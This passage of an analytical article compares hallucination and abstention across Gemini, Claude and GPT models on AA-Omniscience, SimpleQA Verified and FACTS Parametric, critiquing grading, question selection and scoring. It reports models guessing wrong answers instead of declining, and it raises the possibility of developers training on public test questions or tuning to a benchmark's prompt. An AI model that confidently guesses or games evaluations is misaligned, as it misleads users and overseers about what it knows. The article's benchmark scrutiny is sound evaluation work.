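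Moon then showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it, so the model didn't have to estimate its own confidence. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following the rule. Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B, given a prompt written for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the target reached 80%.

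One way around this is to apply the confidence target outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and discarded answers whose probability was below the target. At a target of 0.5, this worked clearly better than giving the model the option to say "I abstain". At 0.75, it worked worse than that option when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another.

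Developers can also train models for this skill. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a fixed deduction during training teaches a model only one balance between answering and declining. The paper's method trains the model to follow different targets, and it reports fine control over that balance without an outside filter. Moon had less success with a 7-billion-parameter model. After training on two targets, the model did not consistently follow others, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt.

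## November 2025: AA-Omniscience separates knowledge from guessing

On November 16, 2025, Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues that has 6,000 specialist questions and takes off a point for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues cite OpenAI researchers' argument, made two months earlier, that tests reward guessing as a reason for the deduction. The launch results covered 36 models. Two of these, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions because it declined less often.

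By late 2025 many chatbots could search the web, so a test of memory needed some justification. Jackson and colleagues argue that searching well requires knowledge of the subject. In their example, a user asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

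### Questions written by an AI agent

Trainers wrote SimpleQA's questions by hand, whereas an automated agent running on GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions for AA-Omniscience, and people only review them. The agent takes facts from the latest versions of first-party documentation and other well-recognized publications and turns them into questions with one short, exact answer.

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because they account for 44% of US wages and people working in them increasingly use language models. SimpleQA's questions about awards, football and television are much less relevant to people's work.

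One draft question, about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another, about what error "the example" throws, made no sense without the source page, so the agent rewrote it to name the JavaScript operation. The agent rejected a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine as hopelessly ambiguous, and one about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because knowing that date has nothing to do with knowing Python.

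Each question is meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answer. To ensure this, Jackson and colleagues ran every question on models from many developers and used the results to choose the final set. They do not name the models or say how many had to fail a question for it to be included. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first made public in 2025, so a model with older training data was at little disadvantage at launch.

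### A prompt that asks for caution

Before each question, the model receives the topic and instructions to give only the answer and to be clear if it does not know or needs more context or tools. The prompt adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Jackson and colleagues describe this as telling the model to answer only if it is confident, but the wording is looser. The prompt leaves out the one-point deduction and the 50% confidence target it implies.

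On AA-Omniscience, testers tell every model that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, whereas they have sometimes run SimpleQA without any rule about guessing. A high AA hallucination rate therefore means that a model kept guessing despite the instruction, so the rate partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

GPT-5's hallucination rate may depend heavily on the prompt's wording. At high reasoning effort, its AA hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 81%. On SimpleQA, the rate was 89% in OpenAI's own results, but only 25% when Zhao and colleagues ran it at low effort and told it to answer only if it was sure. The extra errors they found at high effort would raise the 25% to only about 40%. The rest of the gap to 81% must come from AA-Omniscience's milder wording, its harder questions or both, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

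An experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B isolates the effect of wording better, because the questions stayed the same. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Gemma rarely abstained when given a prompt written for GPT-4o, so the researchers had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times without changing its meaning. When the confidence target was 100%, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of the 20 versions, and on all of them with the best version. AA-Omniscience uses the same wording for every model, which is fair in one sense, but some models may respond to that wording better than others.

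### Launch results

The table gives the launch figures for four models. The shares of wrong answers and the net scores marked "about" are calculated from the rounded accuracy and hallucination rates. The last column combines abstentions with partially correct answers.

| Model on AA-Omniscience v1 | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 31% | 33% |
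| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 | 49% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released days earlier, came second, and Grok 4 came third. Only these three models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

On accuracy alone, GPT-5 would have tied for first. It got three more questions right per hundred than Claude 4.1 Opus, but about 18 more wrong. Those extra answers help overall only if a wrong answer does less than a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

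Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch. Jackson and colleagues place it among models with "higher reliability", but it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Its rate was low because it declined most of the questions. They report that one model, almost certainly Haiku, attempted only 42% of the questions, while every other model attempted at least 65%. They suggest that such a model could work well with a search tool, because it would look up what it could not answer. That seems right for the questions it declines, but it would still get about half of its attempted answers wrong, and nothing would prompt it to look those up.

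General ability did not predict these results well. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' overall index, which then combined ten tests of mathematics, science, programming and other skills, but they did badly here because they guessed so much. No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version of Grok 4, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

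### Weaknesses of the test

A model that declined every question would have come fourth at launch, but Jackson and colleagues thought this mattered little in practice because no model then declined more than 58% of them. Six months later, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B exceeded that share. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that it declined the vast majority of questions and scored −1, while others of its size scored between −70 and −89. By September 2026 it also had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models the test covered, at 1%. Its score and hallucination rate together imply that it got at most about 1% of the questions right. Declining was the honest choice for a model with almost no specialist knowledge, but a buyer who sorted the table by hallucination rate would have found it at the top.

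Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the deduction for a wrong answer to half a point in a future version. A model that declined every question would still score zero, but more models would score above it. At launch, GPT-5 would have scored about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, reversing their order. But guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than one-third sure of its answer, compared with one-half under the present rule. The test would therefore do less to discourage guessing, which was its purpose.

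As with SimpleQA, the difficulty filter keeps scores low by design and may have been unfair to the models that Jackson and colleagues used to filter the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* acknowledges the same problem with Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers chose questions partly by testing them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models. The methodology discourages comparing those six directly with models that were not used to select questions. Readers cannot apply the same caution to AA-Omniscience without knowing which models were used to filter its questions.

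GPT-5 generated the questions and was also one of the models tested. Jackson and colleagues concede that the phrasing might favor OpenAI's models, though GPT-5 still had a net score well below zero. They also note that all the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not hold for topics such as German tax law.

Another AI model grades the answers. At launch the grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two open-weight models did. They published neither the rate of agreement nor an estimate of how many questions were faulty. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% were.

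Some of the grading rules leave room for judgement. If the stored answer is "100 million", "100.2 million" is correct, but if the stored answer is 28 (in millions of dollars), "28.1 million" is only partially correct. Giving a NumPy version as 1.5 instead of 1.5.0 counts as wrong, although the explanation given to the grader calls that answer "correct but incomplete", which sounds like a partial grade. Marking the same answer as partial instead of wrong raises the net score and lowers the hallucination rate. The rules are lenient on hedging. If a model says it does not know who devised a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the response counts as an abstention, even though Ginet is the stored answer.

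Each model answers the questions only once. To check whether one run was enough, Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and found that their scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. This figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, because on a scale from −100 to 100 it would be less than a third of the amount a single answer changes the score. That would make it less than half a point on the −100 to 100 scale. Repeating the test would therefore change the scores little.

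Scores could change more with a different set of equally hard questions. For a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, the choice of 6,000 questions alone leaves a margin of error of about two points either way. Its score of 4.8 is therefore safely above zero, but Grok 4's is not.

### Changes of grader and questions

Artificial Analysis has changed the grader twice and the questions once since the launch, so the published scores do not form one continuous series.

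| Period | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| From November 2025 | Version 1 (6,000) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| From the first half of 2026 | Version 1 (6,000) | Gemini 3 Flash |
| From August 2026 | Version 1 (6,000) | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| From October 2026 | Version 1.1 (3,000) | GPT-5.6 Luna |

Artificial Analysis made the first change because Google was retiring the old grader. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the switch to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model chosen for its strong agreement with human judgement. It applied the change to all its published results, so scores on the site on any one day are comparable. However, a score quoted in an article from July 2026 may not match the same model's score in September.

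Nobody outside the company can tell how much the new grader changed AA-Omniscience scores. The announcement says that most models moved by less than a point on the overall index, but AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of that index at the time. If the new grader had raised a model's accuracy by five points and cut its hallucination rate by five, the index would have risen by only 0.6 points. The index also included new graders for two other tests and an update to a third, which could have added to this effect or cancelled it.

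Version 1.1, in October 2026, was a much larger change. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with all 600 that it had published with version 1. It also added new questions and corrected an unspecified number of existing questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Removing easy questions lowers accuracy and net score without any change in the model. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 15 has a net score of +35. If the tester removes 20 questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score to about +19. The AA hallucination rate stays at 62.5%, because it is calculated only from wrong answers and declined questions. In practice that rate can change too, since weaker models had missed some of the easy questions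 and every model faces the new ones.

No fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones. Most net scores fell, but Claude Fable 5.1's score at its highest effort setting rose from 43 on Jackson and colleagues' version 1 page in September to 46 on Artificial Analysis's version 1.1 page. Version 1.1 also has half as many questions, which widens the margin of error from the choice of questions to about three points either way for a model with results like those of Claude 4.1 Opus.

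### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions so that developers can test their own models, and keeps the rest private to keep them out of training data. For version 1, Jackson and colleagues released 10% of the questions, chosen so that models would score about the same on the public set as on the full one. They advise against using the public set to judge a model's knowledge of a single field, since it has too few questions on each field.

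When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on its public and private questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher.

This comparison is a weak test of whether models have trained on the public questions. Artificial Analysis had replaced the 600 questions published with version 1, so existing models could hardly have trained on the new ones. The comparison mainly shows that the public set is a fair sample of the whole, and if Artificial Analysis selected it in the same way as the first one, some of the agreement comes from the selection itself. The comparison will be more useful as a baseline for later models. If one does much better on the public questions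 than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones, deliberately or not.

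## Google's models: from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google's Gemini models came to give fewer wrong answers, first by answering more questions correctly and then by declining to answer more often. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got far more questions right than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still guessed at nearly all the rest instead of declining. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, was no more accurate but declined much more often, and Gemini 4 Argon declined even more often in the autumn of 2026. Google also built two of the closed-book tests that measure these changes.

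### How Google built SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues found a lot of repetition among the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA. For example, 119 questions asked when particular Colombian municipalities were founded, and seven asked for the number of a *South Park* episode. The researchers suspected that the trainers' incentives had encouraged near-copies.

They cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages. Keeping one question per source page left 3,095, and removing questions with similar meaning or wording left 2,664. They then dropped 809 questions whose source pages came from publishers that restrict AI developers' use of their sites. An obscure fact may appear on only a few sites, so a model that wasn't trained on those pages would be unlikely to get it right. Balancing the topics and answer types left 1,218, and a search for conflicting sources removed another 145.

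Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers. They gave each stored number an acceptable range, narrow for small counts and wider for large estimates, whereas the old rules required a match to the last significant figure. For example, the stored answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, so a reply of 8,333 was wrong under the old rules but is right under the new ones.

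Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues removed disputed questions and added the ranges, so faults in the original test had probably lowered the model's score by a few points. To make the test harder, they then removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, and the F-score fell to 55.6.

Google's researchers had used the same three models earlier to favour hard questions, which may have disadvantaged those models and their close relatives. On the new version, GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA and Claude Sonnet 4's was 4.4 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.5 points higher. But Google's selection didn't create Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5, which was about 4.6 points on the original and 3.3 on the new version.

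The table gives some of the launch results. The wrong answers and net scores are calculated from the published accuracy and share of questions attempted.

| Model on SimpleQA Verified | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | +11.7 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | +7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | −19.7 |
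| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | −41.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | −63.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but Pro gave four more right answers per hundred questions, roughly the number that GPT-5 declined and Pro did not. The smaller Gemini models also guessed, though they recalled far fewer facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got half as many questions right as Pro but declined only 3% of them.

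### FACTS Parametric

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's second closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, which has 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private. The test is part of a suite that also covers images, web search and supplied documents. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning tests and competitions, runs the models.

Cheng and colleagues chose the least common topics among questions that many people ask. Some questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, drafted an answer to each question, and the researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the draft. They then tested five open-weight models without search and kept only the questions that all five failed. Three people then checked each remaining question and answer.

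Cheng and colleagues selected the questions with open-weight models, which avoided penalizing any of the commercial models in the ranking. But Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and graded the replies, which could still have favoured Google. When they used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 as graders, they got the same ranking. This makes bias in the grading less likely, but it doesn't test for bias in the choice of questions.

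In the next table, "wrong" covers every reply that was neither right nor an abstention, so it may include a few that the grader could not classify.

| Model on FACTS Parametric | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 35% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 34% | 7.9% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55% | 14.0% |
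| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16% | 67.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, although it declined to answer only a tenth as often. GPT-5 mini had the lowest error rate, but only because it declined two-thirds of the questions.

Cheng and colleagues rank models by accuracy, although they acknowledge that this rewards guessing. They rank o3 just above GPT-5, even though o3 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions.

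### Gemini 3 Pro: more right answers and as much guessing

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and that the error rate on FACTS Parametric fell by 35%. Google built both tests, so the best confirmation comes from AA-Omniscience, where the gain was about as large. The next table uses results that Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026 for version 1 of that test. The last three columns are calculated, and "neither" combines abstentions with partially correct answers.

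| Model on AA-Omniscience v1 | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.0% | 87.4% | 53.3% | 7.7% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (low effort) | 47.1% | 84.9% | 44.9% | 8.0% | +2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 55.9% | 90.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% | +16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 54.0% | 92.2% | 42.4% | 3.6% | +12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 49.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% | +33 |
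| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.4% | 81.6% | 51.9% | 11.7% | −16 |

At launch, Gemini 3 Pro's AA hallucination rate was 88% and its net score was 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the net score mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points above Grok 4's. The March figures are slightly higher, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the grader. The accuracy of GPT-5 and Grok 4 had also risen by about two points.

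Gemini 3 Pro could be the most accurate model and still have one of the highest hallucination rates because accuracy is measured over all questions, while the hallucination rate covers only those the model failed to answer correctly. At high effort, Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 44 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 40 of those 44. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 61 and gave wrong answers to 53 of them. The newer model failed on fewer questions, but a slightly larger share of those failures were wrong answers. Part of this small increase may be because the questions it still missed were harder on average.

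When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to guess, its accuracy on SimpleQA did not change, so it was evidently already guessing by default. Its net score rose when they discarded answers on which two attempts disagreed, so it still had some usable information about its uncertainty.

More thinking helped Gemini 3 Pro recall facts but did not make it more cautious. At high effort, it got nine more questions right per hundred than at low effort, and five fewer wrong. Its AA hallucination rate still rose because the share of questions it declined or partly answered halved. A buyer comparing only that rate would have chosen low effort, which gave more wrong answers.

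Gemini 3 Pro was eight points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro even at low effort, so extra thinking explains at most part of the gain. Most of the improvement seems to come from better stored knowledge, or better access to it without long reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, sold as the faster and cheaper model, came within two points of Gemini 3 Pro. Google has not published parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it improved its training or made its models larger.

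### Gemini 3.1 Pro: almost the same accuracy, far fewer guesses

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was much less likely to guess than Gemini 3 Pro. Its AA hallucination rate was 50%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at launch and 91% for Gemini 3 Pro in the March table. The March figure is the fairer comparison because Artificial Analysis listed both models together.

On the test's 6,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 39 fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 1,067 fewer wrong ones. The number of questions it declined or answered only partly rose by 1,106. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld that many answers at random, it would have lost about 640 right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was therefore much better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold, unless it had also learned many new facts that made up for right answers it no longer gave. The totals can't rule that out, but a large gain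 and a large loss would be unlikely to cancel almost exactly.

Its net score doubled as a result. In April 2026 its net score of 33 was still the highest that Artificial Analysis listed. GPT-5.5 had become the most accurate model by then, but its net score was only 20.

The change didn't extend to all of Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose model card Google published two weeks after 3.1 Pro's, still guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. Google's tuning had also raised the rate before. Jackson and colleagues list two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on. The September 2025 update raised the AA hallucination rate from 71% to 89%, while accuracy rose only from 25% to 29%.

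### Gemini 4: caution at two levels of effort

Gemini 4 Argon gave slightly fewer right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and far fewer wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on version 1 the model had an accuracy of 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a hallucination rate of 15%. That works out to about 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, a third as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro gave. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong, so the two models had nearly the same net score, 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Argon would have scored higher than Astra if the deduction for each wrong answer had been 1.2 points instead of one.

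Version 1.1 of the test replaced these figures within a month. Argon's accuracy fell to 48.3%, as expected after Artificial Analysis removed easy questions, but its hallucination rate also fell, from 15% to 4.3%. This drop doesn't show that the model improved further, because the test had changed.

Much of the drop may be due to faulty questions, some of which Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected for version 1.1. A model that answers only when it is nearly certain makes few real errors, so questions with wrong answers in the answer key can account for a large share of its recorded errors. The same faults would have little effect on the error rate of a model that guesses freely, and GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Google may also have changed Argon between the two tests, since it was still rolling the model out to selected users during the first.

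Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October. It allows a cleaner comparison because users can set how much effort it puts into reasoning, while the stored facts stay the same at every setting. The counts in the last three columns are again calculated.

| Model on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Neither | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48.3% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 49.5% | +46 |
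| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 48.9% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 49.0% | +47 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% | +54 |

At medium effort, Carbon looks almost identical to Argon. At high effort, it got 9.4 more questions right per hundred and 2.6 more wrong. The extra right answers are worth the extra errors unless a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer may well do that much harm to someone who uses a model to look up drug doses without checking them.

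Higher reasoning effort raised accuracy by about nine points for both Carbon and Gemini 3 Pro, though on different versions of the test. Gemini 3 Pro rarely declined to answer, and its wrong answers fell by about half as much as its right answers rose. Carbon's abstentions and partial answers fell, while its wrong answers rose slightly. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning changes both what a model can recall and how readily it answers.

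The comparison is also a reason not to treat accuracy as a direct measure of knowledge. If Artificial Analysis had tested Carbon only at medium effort, it would have underestimated the model's knowledge. Argon may likewise have stored more than its 48.3% accuracy suggests.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon's hallucination rate at high effort as 11%, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports 4.2% and describes it as how often Carbon hallucinates on factual questions. That description overstates the errors, since only about 2% of all Carbon's replies were wrong at the setting used for that figure. Voss's article also doesn't give the effort level, although the rate is nearly three times as high at high effort. This problem will grow as Google adds settings. Artificial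 Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists four effort levels for Neon, which Google released on November 18.

### Why Argon scores 75.6% on SimpleQA Verified

Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience v1.1, but it answered 75.6% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, 3.5 points more than Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Argon must therefore have attempted at least three-quarters of the SimpleQA Verified questions.

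Much of the gap between the tests comes from the difficulty of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 55.9% on AA-Omniscience v1. It tried to answer almost every question, so abstention can explain very little of that 16-point difference. SimpleQA Verified relies heavily on encyclopedias, while AA-Omniscience uses specialist questions meant for experts.

Argon's gap on the same two tests is about 26 points, ten more than Gemini 3 Pro's. Most of the extra ten points are probably right answers that Argon withheld on AA-Omniscience, where Jackson and colleagues' prompt warns every model against guessing. When Haas and colleagues introduced SimpleQA Verified, they tested each model with the standard settings that outside developers get. If Google tested Argon without a warning against guessing, the model may have attempted a larger share of the questions on SimpleQA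 Verified.

Another possible cause is that some of SimpleQA's public questions entered Argon's training data, which would raise its SimpleQA score without improving its recall of specialist facts.

Whichever explanation matters most, the result is evidence against the idea that Argon became cautious because it knew less. Its accuracy was five points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the test that penalizes wrong answers, but higher than Gemini 3 Pro's on the test that does not. The 75.6% score doesn't show whether Argon declined or guessed on the other 24.4% of the questions. Its caution carries over to ordinary trivia if it declined most of them, but depends on the prompt if it guessed.

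### What Google has said about the change

Google does not appear to have explained what it changed in training to make Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Gemini 4 models decline more often. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. Google's launch material for Argon included some wording about hedging. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit of Google's claims, tried 20 prompts on hedging but did not rank models by the results. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none for Carbon or Neon.

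The results suggest that post-training caused the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its accuracy was almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, as one would expect if Google changed only how the model used its stored facts. Google could have rewarded abstentions or penalized wrong answers during reinforcement learning, which has worked in experiments on smaller models.

A narrower explanation is that Google taught the models to follow instructions not to guess, like the one in AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis had published its prompt and a tenth of its questions three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so Google had time to tune the model for them. Such training would help users who tell a model not to guess but do little for those who just type a question. Running Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on the same questions, with and without the instruction, would distinguish the two explanations.

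## Anthropic's models: from Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude models became more likely to guess when they couldn't answer a question, roughly the opposite of the change in Google's Gemini models. In 2025, Claude models declined many questions that Gemini guessed at. By the autumn of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but guessed at most of the questions it couldn't answer, while the Gemini 4 models declined most of theirs. The change was not steady. Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 40% fewer wrong answers than Opus 4.6, almost entirely because it declined more often. Fable 5, released in June 2026, answered far more questions correctly than Opus 4.8 and declined far less often.

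### Claude 4 and 4.5: frequent abstention

When Haas and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on SimpleQA Verified, both models declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions. The table also includes two outside results for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. One is from Kalai and colleagues' trial, with no scoring rule stated, and the other is from Cheng and colleagues' FACTS Parametric. Some of the table's figures for wrong answers, abstentions and net scores are calculated from the published results.

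| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | SimpleQA Verified | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SimpleQA Verified | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | FACTS Parametric | 30.5% | 55% | 14.0% | −25 |

Sonnet 4 abstained slightly more often than Opus 4 but still gave more wrong answers. When it did answer, it was wrong 63% of the time, compared with 46% for Opus 4. Anthropic's models weren't the only ones that abstained often, as GPT-5 mini declined to answer 60% of the same questions.

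Opus 4.5 tended to decline the SimpleQA questions it was more likely to get wrong. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 55% right. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess on the ones it had declined, it got about a quarter right.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 compares the model with earlier Claude models on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set with the same name as one used for Claude 3. Two other Claude models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 had the highest share of correct answers on all three tests, and on SimpleQA Verified it beat earlier Claude models by 11 percentage points. Its share of wrong answers was similar to theirs on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience but higher on SimpleQA Verified. Anthropic concluded that it was still far from eliminating factual hallucinations in models without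 tools.

Thinking explains part of the change. Opus 4.5 without thinking got about as many SimpleQA Verified questions right as Opus 4.1 did with it. Turning thinking on raised accuracy and reduced unsure replies on both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, though not on 100Q-Hard. Zhao and colleagues had found much the same in Sonnet 4. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, thezvi warns that higher effort often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer.

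Haas and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 with the standard settings for outside developers, presumably without extended thinking, whereas later tests often used high effort. Some of the apparent fall in abstention across the Claude series may therefore come from the settings rather than the models.

### What Anthropic says about declining to answer

Anthropic describes the behavior it wants from Claude more clearly than the training it uses to produce it. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it trains Claude to answer when it is confident, to decline when it is not, and to avoid inventing facts or sources. The Opus 4.5 card says that Claude models learn to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Neither statement specifies how confident Claude must be to answer. A model that answers when it is 50% sure and one that answers only when it is 90% sure could both fit the description,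 but their error rates would be very different.

Anthropic also publishes Claude's constitution, a document describing the values and behaviour it wants from the model, and says it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic uses 15 criteria to check whether a model follows it. One is whether the model is truthful, calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which favours admitting ignorance on factual questions. Another is whether the model treats caution as having downsides instead of as the safe default, so declining to answer such questions too readily counts against it.

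Another Claude model scored about 1,000 artificial conversations on 15 criteria for following Anthropic's constitution, and Mythos 5 was best or statistically tied for best on every criterion. But Mythos 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of Anthropic's four closed-book tests. A high score for following the constitution is therefore poor evidence of a low error rate on factual questions.

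*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides the most direct evidence of what determines whether a Claude model answers a question, though it studied an older, small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the model's internal activity and found features, meaning patterns of activity with a recognizable role, that are active by default and push the model towards saying it can't answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress these default features and the model answers. The model declines to answer about an invented person, Michael Batkin, because nothing suppresses them. When the researchers intervened on these features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

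This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall a suitable title.

If the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way in Opus 4.5, which nobody has shown, it could help explain why Opus 4.5 declined a third of SimpleQA's questions but only 14% of those on FACTS Parametric. Cheng and colleagues' FACTS questions, which many people ask but open-weight models failed, may combine familiar names with facts that models struggle to recall. This explanation is an inference, and the two tests also differed in their prompts and possibly in their thinking settings.

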